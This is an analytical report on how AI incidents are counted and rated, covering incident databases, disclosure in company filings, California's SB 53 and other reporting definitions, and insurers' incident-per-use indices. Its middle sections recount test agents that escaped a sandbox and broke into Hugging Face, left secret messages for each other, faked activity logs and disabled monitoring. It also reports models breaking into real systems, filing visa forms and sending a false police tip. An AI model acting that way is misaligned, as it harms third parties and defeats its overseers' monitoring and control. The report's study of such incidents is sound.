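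Suppose each fatal crash counts as €2 million of harm and each refused benefit as €2,000. The 100 crashes and the 100,000 refusals then do €200 million of harm each, and the true average harm per case is about €4,000. The average in the database is about €482,000, about 120 times the true figure. Refusals cause half of the actual harm but make up only 0.3% of the recorded harm.

Better reporting of the milder harm would again lower the average severity. If a new law made agencies tell people when software refuses their claim, the attribution rate for refusals might double to 40%. The number of entries would then rise by 76%, from 337 to 593, and average severity would fall by 43%, to about €275,000. A reader could conclude that AI was failing more often but less severely.

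The actual rise from 233 to 362 incidents is just as ambiguous. If the reporting probability stayed the same, harmful events per use rose by 29% if AI use grew by 20% in 2025, but fell by 22% if use doubled.

Harmless failures distort average severity in a different way, because the databases would leave most of them out even if somebody reported every one. Imagine that a chatbot gives 1,000 wrong answers about tax. Users spot 990 of them, and the other ten cost €300 each. The average is €3 per wrong answer or €300 per harmful one:

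average over all failures = share that do harm × average over harmful failures

Both averages are valid, like the two lenders' figures for loss given default, but mixing them causes the same error as mixing definitions of default. A test of the chatbot might measure how often its answers are wrong, while an incident database includes only the wrong answers that did harm. Multiplying the test's error rate by the database's average harm per incident would overstate the expected harm 100-fold.

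### Near misses are only partly like cures

Near misses seem like the counterpart of loan cures, since both are failures that end with little or no loss. The OECD classifies them as hazards, while the AI Incident Database includes a small number of them as incidents. One classification on the database's website labels 41 incidents as harm, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear.

Near misses are only partly comparable to cured loans. A bank sees every cure because it follows each loan until the case ends, whereas a near miss is recorded only if somebody finds it interesting enough to publicise. The AI Incident Database also requires something outside the AI system to have prevented the harm. For example, a scam that uses a cloned voice counts as a near miss if a bank employee stops the customer from sending money, but editors usually wouldn't count it if the AI's own safeguards had stopped it.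 An AI company's safeguards could therefore prevent 1,000 harms without any of them being recorded.

Hazards made up 37% of the OECD's entries in mid-2026, but they can't all be treated as incidents with zero harm. The definition of a hazard also covers circumstances that might lead to harm in the future, and Mengesha and colleagues found reports of potential vulnerabilities among the entries. Such a report is more like a bank's concern about a borrower who is still paying than a record of a failure that caused no harm.

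The closest match to a cure may be an incident whose harm someone later reversed, such as a wrongly suspended account that the company restored. It enters the database as a harm, though the lasting damage turns out to be small. To use such cases as a bank uses cures, the editors would have to follow every incident to its end, but Atherton and McGregor's guide makes notes on later developments optional.

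### What companies tell investors

Companies' own disclosures might cover some of the incidents that journalists miss. *Whose Risks Count?*, the November 2026 study of 1,901 incidents, tests this idea. The researchers combined the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, then removed duplicates and entries without actual harm, which left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. They also collected 18,229 filings that 328 companies had made to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator that requires listed companies to disclose risks that matter to investors.

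Language models sorted the incidents and the companies' AI warnings into the same 24 types of risk. Human coders checked samples and mostly agreed with the labels. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed with the SEC both before and after the event, so the researchers could check whether its filings had ever mentioned that type of risk, even if they didn't mention the incident itself.

Even by this lenient standard, the companies never disclosed the type of risk behind 50% of the incidents. They disclosed it both before and after the event for 44.5%, and only afterwards for 5.2%. Their filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of "social system harms", such as disinformation and the concentration of power.

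Companies that list many risks would match more incidents by chance, so the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year. With random matching, companies would have warned in advance of 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms. The real figures were 62% and 1%. Chance could explain much of the first figure, but not why the second was so low.

Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) themselves, so SEC filings can't replace news stories as a source of incidents. This share doesn't measure concealment, because companies have to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a single chatbot error rarely affects Alphabet's value.

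Disclosure in company filings can also change quickly. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in the filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. A measure of risk based on AI warnings in filings would have risen steeply over those years, in large part because companies wrote about more kinds of AI risk after the release of ChatGPT.

Matching to SEC filings also changed the mix of incidents. Malicious use made up 43% of the 9,001 incidents but 8% of the 1,901 matched incidents, mostly because many stories about deepfakes and scams don't name the company behind the AI. OpenAI was missing because it was not an SEC registrant, although the researchers linked it to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. The 50% figure therefore describes large listed companies, and five of them account for 76% of the matches.

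### Learning from cases

The people who run the databases know these limits. McGregor modelled the AI Incident Database on aviation, where investigators study each accident so that other airlines don't repeat it. An engineer can learn from one well-documented case without any denominator. Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure, and they describe the database as weakest when people treat it as a complete census. The OECD is also careful. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* compares the shares of coverage that 14 themes receive, which can be measured from news data.

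Critics doubt that the AI Incident Database succeeds even at teaching engineers, because news stories rarely contain enough technical detail to prevent the next failure. Richards and colleagues accept this criticism but think the database is more useful for studying how companies, victims and lawmakers react. However, few companies had reacted publicly. Only 48 of the 962 incidents had a report that the editors had tagged as a response.

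The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* cites an 81-fold fall in aviation deaths since 1970, adjusted for the miles passengers flew. Without that denominator, the growth in air travel would have hidden much of the improvement.

The databases do supply a lower bound on harm, as Mengesha and colleagues argue, because there must be at least as many harmful events as the real ones listed. They think this holds for most types of harm even if a database counts some events twice. The bound is safest for harms like the refused benefits, where the databases miss nearly every case. For well-covered harms, duplicates could push the count above the true number. If the OECD's monitor picked up 81 of 100 fatal crashes and split each into two entries, it would show 162. Some entries may also turn out not to have involved AI, because incidents are often allegations.

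Better data would have to come from the companies that run the systems, and McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains why they don't share it. A company that records an AI incident documents a harm that a plaintiff could sue over, and it may have to hand that record over in court. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. The verdict probably made company lawyers even more cautious.

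Governments could collect the data instead, as they do for plane crashes and side effects of medicines. McGregor thinks this is politically hard because the records would expose powerful companies to lawsuits. Data on security flaws is easier to collect, since companies already share it and generally benefit. He therefore advises governments to start with AI security incidents and expand later. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define a wider range of incident terms and create a path to federal reporting.

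Starting with security is a sensible way to get some reporting started, but it would make coverage more uneven for a while. If governments recorded most security incidents while records of other harms still depended on news coverage, security would appear to be a growing share of AI's problems. Labelling these records as security incidents, as McGregor recommends, would at least let analysts separate them before pooling the data.

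Many companies already collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports. He suggests that their lawyers turn this material into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. For measuring harm rates, these records have two advantages over any news database. They can include failures that did no harm, and the company that holds them can count how often people used the product. But McGregor's proposal would keep these records inside the company, so outsiders still couldn't calculate the rate.

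## The Hugging Face incident: one event under several definitions of a reportable failure

AI companies rarely publish their internal records of failures, but several released parts of them in the second half of 2026. An attack on Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and datasets, prompted the releases. Hugging Face revealed the break-in on 16 July, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

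OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced (OpenAI, 2026). The models got out of a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the attack. About 700 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) took part over roughly two and a half days, according to a legal complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

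The number of incidents depends on what is counted. Counting attacks gives one. Counting victims gives at least five, because OpenAI later found that its models had also used four accounts on four other services. Counting agents gives 700. ORX's rule for banks, which treats losses with the same underlying cause as one event, would give one.

### California's threshold

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US state law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

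Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Shortly before the bill passed, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out the definition's four categories in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The right-hand column is an unofficial reading of that text.

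| Category | Hugging Face attack |
| --- | --- |
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) that "results in death or bodily injury" | No |
| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | No, the harm was far too small |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | No, control was lost but nobody was hurt |
| A model's use of "deceptive techniques" to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring | Arguable |

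A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The Hugging Face attack involved a qualifying kind of conduct, but on a much smaller scale.

The fourth category doesn't require harm, and the case for applying it is stronger than the official statement suggests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring.

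This category also requires that the deception happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and that it show "materially increased catastrophic risk". "This behavior" seems to mean deceiving the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. If that reading is right, the exclusion doesn't apply, although KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Whether the incident qualifies would then depend on whether the faked logs showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Reasonable people could disagree about that, much as two banks can disagree about whether a borrower is unlikely to pay.

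Snow made the official statement on 10 August, before METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published their findings in late August. Those findings are some of the best public evidence for the fourth category.

### Leaving out events without harm

In 2025, lawmakers responded to opponents' concerns by narrowing some categories in SB 53 to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

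Counting only the losses of control that injure someone is similar to dropping cures from a bank's default data. Suppose developers lose control of their models 100 times in a year. Nobody is hurt in 98 of these cases, and five people are injured in each of the other two. Counting every loss of control gives 100 incidents with an average of 0.1 injuries, while counting only those with injuries gives two incidents with an average of five. The narrower definition reduces the number of incidents by 98% and raises average severity 50-fold, but the total is ten injuries under both definitions.

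A bank that used California's approach would wait to record a default until it had lost money, which EU rules don't allow.

The comparison with cures fails in two ways. First, a bank that leaves out cures can usually find them in its payment records, but California can't recover the events that fall below its threshold, because developers never have to report them. Second, many cures cost almost nothing, while events without injuries can still do real damage. Hugging Face had to contain and investigate the attack, which exposed its customers' data. None of this harm would appear in a total based on reportable incidents, even if every developer obeyed the law.

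An absence of reports also does not show that developers are obeying the law. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at the August hearing that none of the companies had met the law's thresholds when it passed, and that it was "unclear" whether anyone was complying. If California receives no reports, there may have been no critical incidents, or developers may have missed them or chosen not to report them.

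### The same attack under other definitions

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also require developers to report certain safety incidents to state authorities (LaRoche, 2026, *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*). Neither law takes effect until January 2027, so neither applied to the attack. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), SB 53 inspired both laws, so a similar attack in 2027 could raise some of the same questions about harm.

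The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its consequences: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Access to five datasets is a doubtful case, but it might qualify if the data included personal information, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. The Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. This exemption fits the unreleased model better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model OpenAI named.

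The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI fits the incident more closely. Under the code, developers should report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days.

The OECD's definition is broader still, since it also covers indirect harm and violations of legal rights. The OECD's monitor has an entry on similar break-ins by another company's models, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). According to the entry's AI-generated explanation, a malfunction "directly caused unauthorized access" to real systems. The OECD says the monitor's entries don't represent its official views.

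In October 2026, three US federal agencies published voluntary guidance that defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and compromises its operator's controls, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. An attack that somebody else directs, for example by planting instructions for the agent to find, generally doesn't count.

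| Definition | What it requires | Did the attack count? | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Injury, catastrophic harm or dangerous deception | No | Official statement |
| New York, RAISE Act | Not in force in July 2026 | No duty to report | Reading |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Not in force in July 2026 | No duty to report | Reading |
| EU AI Act | Serious harm of a listed type | Doubtful | Reading |
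| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | Probably | Reading |
| OECD | Direct or indirect harm | Yes | Reading |
| US federal guidance | Uninstructed actions that compromise controls | Yes | Reading |

### What the companies disclosed

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. It leaves them to decide which lesser failures to make public, and their disclosures after July used different cut-offs.

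OpenAI sorted its cases by how much access the models gained. It described the Hugging Face incident as a "platform-level compromise" and said in late July that it had found no other case as severe or as large. In a second group, the models had used exposed credentials to enter individual accounts. In a third, they had used public web services without breaking into anything.

Anthropic reserved the word "incident" for cases in which a model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real systems. It disclosed three of these on 30 July and a fourth on 9 September. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, added a group of "unintended actions", such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around a restriction on data. Anthropic considered these much less severe than the incidents and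 said they had minimal real-world effects.

In one of the milder cases, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US State Department form, but the practice copy didn't load, so the model found the real one. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, according to Hoefer, and the department processed none of them. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

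Google and Meta disclosed less. A Google model hacked three companies in May during a security test, and a Meta model hacked one, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). Google confirmed its cases only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them.

Outsiders also revealed some of OpenAI's cases. Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a public portal for health statistics in June, and complained that the company had taken too long to disclose it. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, according to Mission Local.

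| Company | Break-ins disclosed | Number of runs searched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, plus accounts on other services | Not given in its July announcement |
| Anthropic | Four incidents | 141,006 runs, later about 481 million transcripts |
| Google | Three companies | Not given in the ABC News timeline |
| Meta | One company | Not given in the ABC News timeline |

Comparing the companies by their incident counts (four at Anthropic, three at Google and one at Meta) would be a mistake. Anthropic may have found more because it searched more. The outside firm Irregular ran the tests in which all three companies' models broke in, so some of these cases may share a cause.

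### Anthropic's denominators

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the totals needed to calculate a rate. The denominator is 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The three incidents occurred in six of those runs, because a model attacked the same company in four of them.

Anthropic later found that it had missed some transcripts with internet access, and one of these contained the fourth incident. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed them. Anthropic found the same four incidents again and no others as severe.

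The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own hacking tests on one of the models, Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

| Denominator | Total | Runs with an incident | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
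| UK institute's test runs | 43 | 9 | 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's runs with possible internet access | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Transcripts that Claude reviewed | 9.2 million | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| All transcripts scanned | 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

The highest and lowest rates differ by a factor of about 14 million. Part of the gap comes from the numerator, because the institute counted any harmful action beyond the test's scope, while Anthropic counted break-ins. Most of it probably comes from the denominator. The institute had deliberately switched internet access on and given the model a hacking task, so every run was an opportunity for harm, while most of the 481 million transcripts probably offered no such opportunity. Including them was a sensible way to look for missed incidents, but it makes the rate much less informative.

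The institute's rate has the most relevant denominator, but it comes from only 43 runs, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The measured rate also covers only one model in an unusual situation, so it can't be used to estimate how often Claude does harm in ordinary conversations.

It helps to split the rate into two parts:

incidents per run = chance of a dangerous situation × chance of harm in that situation

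Anthropic estimated the second part in a simulation of one of its incidents. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time. If one run in 10,000 left a model in such a situation by mistake, Claude Mythos 5 would cause an incident in one run in 12,500, and the newer models in about one in 33,000. If the company made these mistakes a tenth as often, even Claude Mythos 5 would cause an incident in only one run in 125,000.

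A falling incident rate could therefore reflect better-behaved models or better-isolated tests. The difference matters to anyone who plans to use the model outside a test. Even the simulated rates need careful interpretation, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to the real world.

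Even a large search may miss incidents. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the target as simulated. The wider search did find that incident again, but this is limited reassurance because its designers already knew about it.

Discovery can also be slow. Anthropic's model sent the false police tip in July, but the company didn't detect it until late September. An August count of July's incidents would have left it out.

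### Two developers with the same conduct

Different reporting cut-offs can make equally safe developers look very different. Suppose Developers A and B each carry out 1 million test runs and lose control of their models 100 times. At each company, 80 cases do no harm, 15 cost €20,000 each, and five cost €500,000 each. Losses total €2.8 million per company. Developer A reports every loss of control, while Developer B reports only cases that cost at least €100,000.

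| | Developer A | Developer B | Pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test runs | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Actual losses of control | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Reported incidents | 100 | 5 | 105 |
| Reported harm | €2.8 million | €2.5 million | €5.3 million |
| Reported incidents per million runs | 100 | 5 | 52.5 |
| Average severity | €28,000 | €500,000 | €50,476 |
| Reported harm per run | €2.80 | €2.50 | €2.65 |

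A would look 20 times worse than B if ranked by number of incidents, but B would look almost 18 times worse than A if ranked by average severity. Harm per run is the most accurate of the three measures, though B still looks 11% safer because B doesn't report the 15 smaller losses.

A pooled count would attribute 95% of incidents to A. If A then adopted B's threshold, the total would fall from 105 to ten, which a newspaper could report as a 90% improvement even though neither company had become safer.

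As with the two lenders, an insurer that multiplied the pooled severity by each company's own frequency would overestimate the expected harm from A by 80% and underestimate the expected harm from B by 91%.

If A recorded the cost of each case, an analyst can make the counts comparable by discarding A's 95 smaller cases, which leaves five incidents at each company. Nobody outside B can restore B's missing cases. Wide reporting therefore lets analysts count incidents under more than one definition, as long as the reports include enough detail to sort the cases by severity.

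According to Xinhua, California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, the public learned of at most about a third of the incidents the company knew about. This is a rare direct estimate of a reporting probability, but it comes from one side of a lawsuit and excludes any incidents OpenAI had not found. The allegation alone also doesn't show whether the undisclosed incidents were milder.

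### The case for narrow thresholds

California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Workload is one reason to limit what must be reported. Tens of thousands of AI agent incidents are already known, so the office could easily receive 20,000 reports a year. If each report took an hour to read, the office would need about 11 full-time staff to read them all.

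Regulators might also overlook important reports. Even at OpenAI, on-call staff decided that they didn't need to stop the test after a monitoring tool warned the company about suspicious activity on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A regulator that received many more alerts and knew much less about the systems would probably make similar mistakes.

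Hoefer also raises the legal risk McGregor described, that a candid report can be used against the company that wrote it. A company that must describe more events creates more of this material, so it has a reason to investigate less or write vaguely.

SB 53 offers some protection by exempting incident reports from California's public records law, according to the statute's text on the legal site Counsel Stack. The attorney general may still share the reports with lawmakers, the federal government and other state agencies.

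### The case for wide thresholds

Severe events are too rare to reveal much about trends. Suppose a developer loses control of its models 100 times a year, and one of those incidents injures somebody. If the danger doubled, there would be about 200 losses of control and two injuries. The increase from 100 to 200 would be obvious, but the increase from one to two could easily be chance. Using losses of control to track the danger of injury assumes that the proportion causing injuries stays about the same, which an analyst would need to check.

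Near misses can also show which safeguards work. The federal guidance defines a near miss separately, as an event that fell short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. It sets up channels for companies to share information about both incidents and near misses. Separate labels partly address the workload problem, because an agency could investigate the incidents and only count the near misses.

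Matias and Zhang would extend reporting beyond the companies that train models. Once a developer releases a model's weights, anybody can run it on their own computer, where the developer can't see what goes wrong. They also argue that New York's law gives some organisations an incentive not to report, and they recommend making reports easier to file. A broad definition would achieve little if the people who see the failures have no duty to report them, or have good reasons not to.

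In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It defined these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

The word "could" makes this definition much broader than SB 53's, because it doesn't require anyone to have been harmed. The definition is narrow in other respects, as a few of the year's other cases show. The entries below are interpretations of the definitions, not official findings.

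| Event | SB 53 | OpenAI's proposal | Federal control incident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face attack | No, according to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Australian health statistics portal | No | Only if the data were confidential | Probably |
| 20 visa applications | No | Probably not | Probably |
| False tip to the police | No | No | Possibly |

OpenAI's definition covers the kind of failure the company had just had. It would miss a model that wasted police time or filed false paperwork, because neither involves breaking into anything. Definitions based on the most recent incident tend to miss other kinds of failure.

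Some people also suspected a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, a company chief executive, noted that competitors may find extra safeguards harder to afford than OpenAI would (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). This objection applies mainly to the monitoring and security requirements, since reporting an incident that a company has already found should cost much less.

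### The lawsuit and the state's first count

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The case therefore doesn't depend on whether the attack was a critical safety incident. Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about its safety and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). He is seeking changes to OpenAI's practices, the surrender of related profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

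OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI company had identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The case could lead companies to disclose more or less. Bonta cites OpenAI's own reports about agents that disabled their monitoring, which might discourage other companies from publishing such reports. But he also uses the gap between 80 incidents and 27 as evidence of deception, so withholding reports is risky too. The safest response for a company may be to publish its reporting threshold along with its count, so that readers don't mistake a partial list for a full one. Anthropic promised in September to set clear criteria for what it reports and when.

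From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Developers and members of the public can report these incidents through a confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

The total will presumably exclude the Hugging Face attack, since the state has said it fell below the threshold. The first report could therefore show no incidents for 2026, a year in which four major developers disclosed break-ins by their models. The reporting rules don't require developers to submit the number of test runs or uses, so even a total above zero wouldn't give a harm rate. Because the information is anonymised and combined, readers may be unable to recount the incidents under another definition.

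The total could also mix several definitions. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with less powerful models but doesn't require it, so some entries may be voluntary. The office may also let developers follow a federal standard instead, if that standard is at least roughly as strict. The federal standard doesn't have to involve reporting to California. If a large developer followed it and reported only to the federal government, California's count could fall even if the developer had as many incidents as before.

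## Two attempts in 2026 to divide AI incidents by use

Company announcements, surveys and market research provide parts of the denominator missing from California's reporting rules and the public incident lists. Two groups of researchers used these sources in 2026 to estimate whether AI was doing more or less harm per use, and both found signs that it was doing less.

### The insurers' index

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) wanted an AI counterpart to road deaths per mile driven. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents, led the work and published it in July. The group considered the data too mixed to calculate an absolute rate, so it asked only whether incidents had grown faster or slower than use between 2023 and 2025.

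The incident index combines four series:

| Series | What it counts | 2025 level (2023 = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents involving generative or frontier AI | 2.2 |
| Lawsuits | Cases filed over generative or frontier AI | 3.0 |
| OpenAI | Notices about content in the EU, moderation measures OpenAI took on its own initiative, and content it reported to a US child protection centre | 145.8 |
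| Anthropic | Banned accounts, and content reported to the same centre | No usable 2023 figure |

The usage index has five. Spending counts twice, to give business use more weight against the consumer measures.

| Series | 2025 level (2023 = 1) |
| --- | --- |
| Weekly ChatGPT users | 8.5 |
| Monthly users of Google's Gemini | 106 |
| Business spending on access to AI models | 25 |
| Daily ChatGPT messages | No 2023 figure |
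| Tokens (the units of text that models process) | Apparently no 2023 figure |

The levels for ChatGPT and Gemini follow from the published totals.

Indexing means dividing each series by its own 2023 value, so 100 incidents in 2023 and 220 in 2025 become 1 and 2.2. This puts lawsuits and account bans on the same scale but discards their size, so a rise from 10 lawsuits to 30 counts as much as a rise from 100,000 bans to 300,000.

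After averaging the series, Trout and colleagues found that incidents had risen to 3.77 times their 2023 level and use to 19.26 times. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%, to 19.6% of their 2023 level.

### The choice of average

Trout and colleagues say that both indices are simple arithmetic means, but their numbers don't fit that description. Four series with a mean of 3.77 add up to 15.08, so the mean of any three of them could be at most 5.03. Yet the incident index without the AI Incident Database is 5.94.

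A harmonic mean does fit. It divides the number of series by the sum of their reciprocals:

3 ÷ (1/2.2 + 1/3.0 + 1/145.8) = 3.77

The same formula reproduces the published results when one series is missing, and it also works for the usage index. An index like this would result from scaling each series to its 2025 value, averaging the series, and then rescaling the average so that 2023 equals 1.

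A harmonic mean gives the slowest-growing series the most influence. OpenAI's series grew 146-fold, but if it had grown 10,000-fold, the incident index would have risen only from 3.77 to about 3.8. With other kinds of average, the result changes a great deal:

| Average | Incidents | Use | Incidents per unit of use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmonic (fits the published figures) | 3.8 | 19 | 20% |
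| Geometric | 9.9 | 27 | 36% |
| Arithmetic (as described) | 50 | 41 | 122% |

With the method Trout and colleagues describe, incidents per unit of use would have risen by 22%. Nearly all of the rise comes from OpenAI's series, so it isn't good evidence that AI became more dangerous. Without that series, the arithmetic version falls by 94%. The geometric mean is probably the best of the three, because it treats a doubling the same way in every series and doesn't depend on the base year. It still shows a 64% decline.

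### Bans, notices and lawsuits

OpenAI's series has so much influence on the arithmetic version because of the company's reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to law enforcement. These reports are one of three parts of the series, and the other two have no 2023 figures.

In the first half of 2024, OpenAI sent NCMEC 947 reports about 3,252 pieces of content, according to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025), a WIRED article. In the first half of 2025, it sent 75,027 reports about 74,559 pieces of content. Reports grew 79-fold and content 23-fold, while ChatGPT's weekly users roughly quadrupled. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page.

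The number of reports can exceed the number of separate cases, because OpenAI may send several reports about the same user or piece of content and includes follow-up reports in the total. Trout and colleagues instead count pieces of content, which avoids some of this double counting. But "content" includes both uploaded files and typed requests, so a request that the model refuses can count as much as an image.

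Bans are even harder to interpret as incidents. Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot for fraud, and the company raises the share it catches from 20% to 60%. Bans triple from 2,000 to 6,000, so the incident index would get worse, even though the number of fraudsters still at work halves from 8,000 to 4,000.

Trout and colleagues acknowledge the problem and argue that it makes their result conservative, because counting prevented harm inflates the incident index. Counting prevented harm does raise each year's total, but the index measures growth. If prevented cases were half of the total in both 2023 and 2025, including them would not change the measured growth. The result is conservative only if prevented cases became a larger share of the total over that period.

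A change of policy can also look like a rise in incidents. When OpenAI withdrew a feature that let people make their ChatGPT conversations searchable, it removed the existing links in bulk. Trout and colleagues found that these removals made up more than 80% of the own-initiative moderation measures in OpenAI's figures for 2024. They excluded the removals because counting them would have raised the 2024 figure at least fivefold. The EU figures come from disclosures required by the Digital Services Act, such as OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025*, and can include several notices about the same incident.

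The lawsuits come from a George Washington University database with 415 entries. Trout and colleagues removed four duplicates, searched for terms such as "chatbot" and "deepfake", and kept the 173 cases filed between 2023 and 2025. Some are copyright disputes over training data. That kind of harm occurs when a company trains a model, so there is little reason for it to grow with the number of people who later use the model. The series also misses many cases. The same report cites a news article reporting about 800 lawsuits by US consumers in 2025 alone, up 140% in a year.

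Only one of the comparisons in the appendix takes its numerator and denominator from the same company. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the number of actions and reports per message fell by 12.5%. By contrast, dividing entries in the AI Incident Database by business spending gives a fall of 91% from 2023 to 2025. But most of those incidents happened to consumers, and the number of weekly ChatGPT users grew much more slowly than business spending. Dividing by ChatGPT users instead gives a fall of 74%.

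### Leaving out one source at a time

To see whether any one source was responsible for the decline, Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio leaving out each of the nine series in turn, then each pair. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 variants. The exception leaves out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits. OpenAI's series then determines the growth in incidents, and the ratio rises more than sevenfold. Trout and colleagues attribute this rise to the missing 2023 data.

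Of the 45 variants, 24 end at the same value as another variant or as the original index. This is because three of the nine series apparently have no usable 2023 figure, so removing them can't change the growth from 2023 to 2025.

A larger problem is that leaving out sources reveals a bias only if some sources don't have it. Suppose AI became no safer per use, so harmful events grew 19.26-fold along with use. Suppose also that each source recorded 10% of events in 2023 but only 2% in 2025. Every incident series would then grow 3.85-fold, and the ratio would fall to 20% whichever series the researchers removed. The decline would seem robust even though AI had become no safer.

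A drop of this size is plausible for the AI Incident Database. To keep recording the same share of events, its editors would have had to handle about 19 times as many incidents in 2025 as in 2023, and journalists would have had to write about them all. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing under-reporting outweighs the effect of greater media attention. If they are right, the true fall in incidents per use was smaller than the fall in this series.

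Reporting delays may also exaggerate the decline. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found an average delay of 170 days between an event and its reporting in a sample of automated-vehicle incidents from the database. With that delay, an event in mid-December 2025 would be reported in early June 2026, after the 11 May access date that Trout and colleagues list. Other kinds of incident may reach the press sooner, but some 2025 cases were probably still missing from the database when they accessed it.

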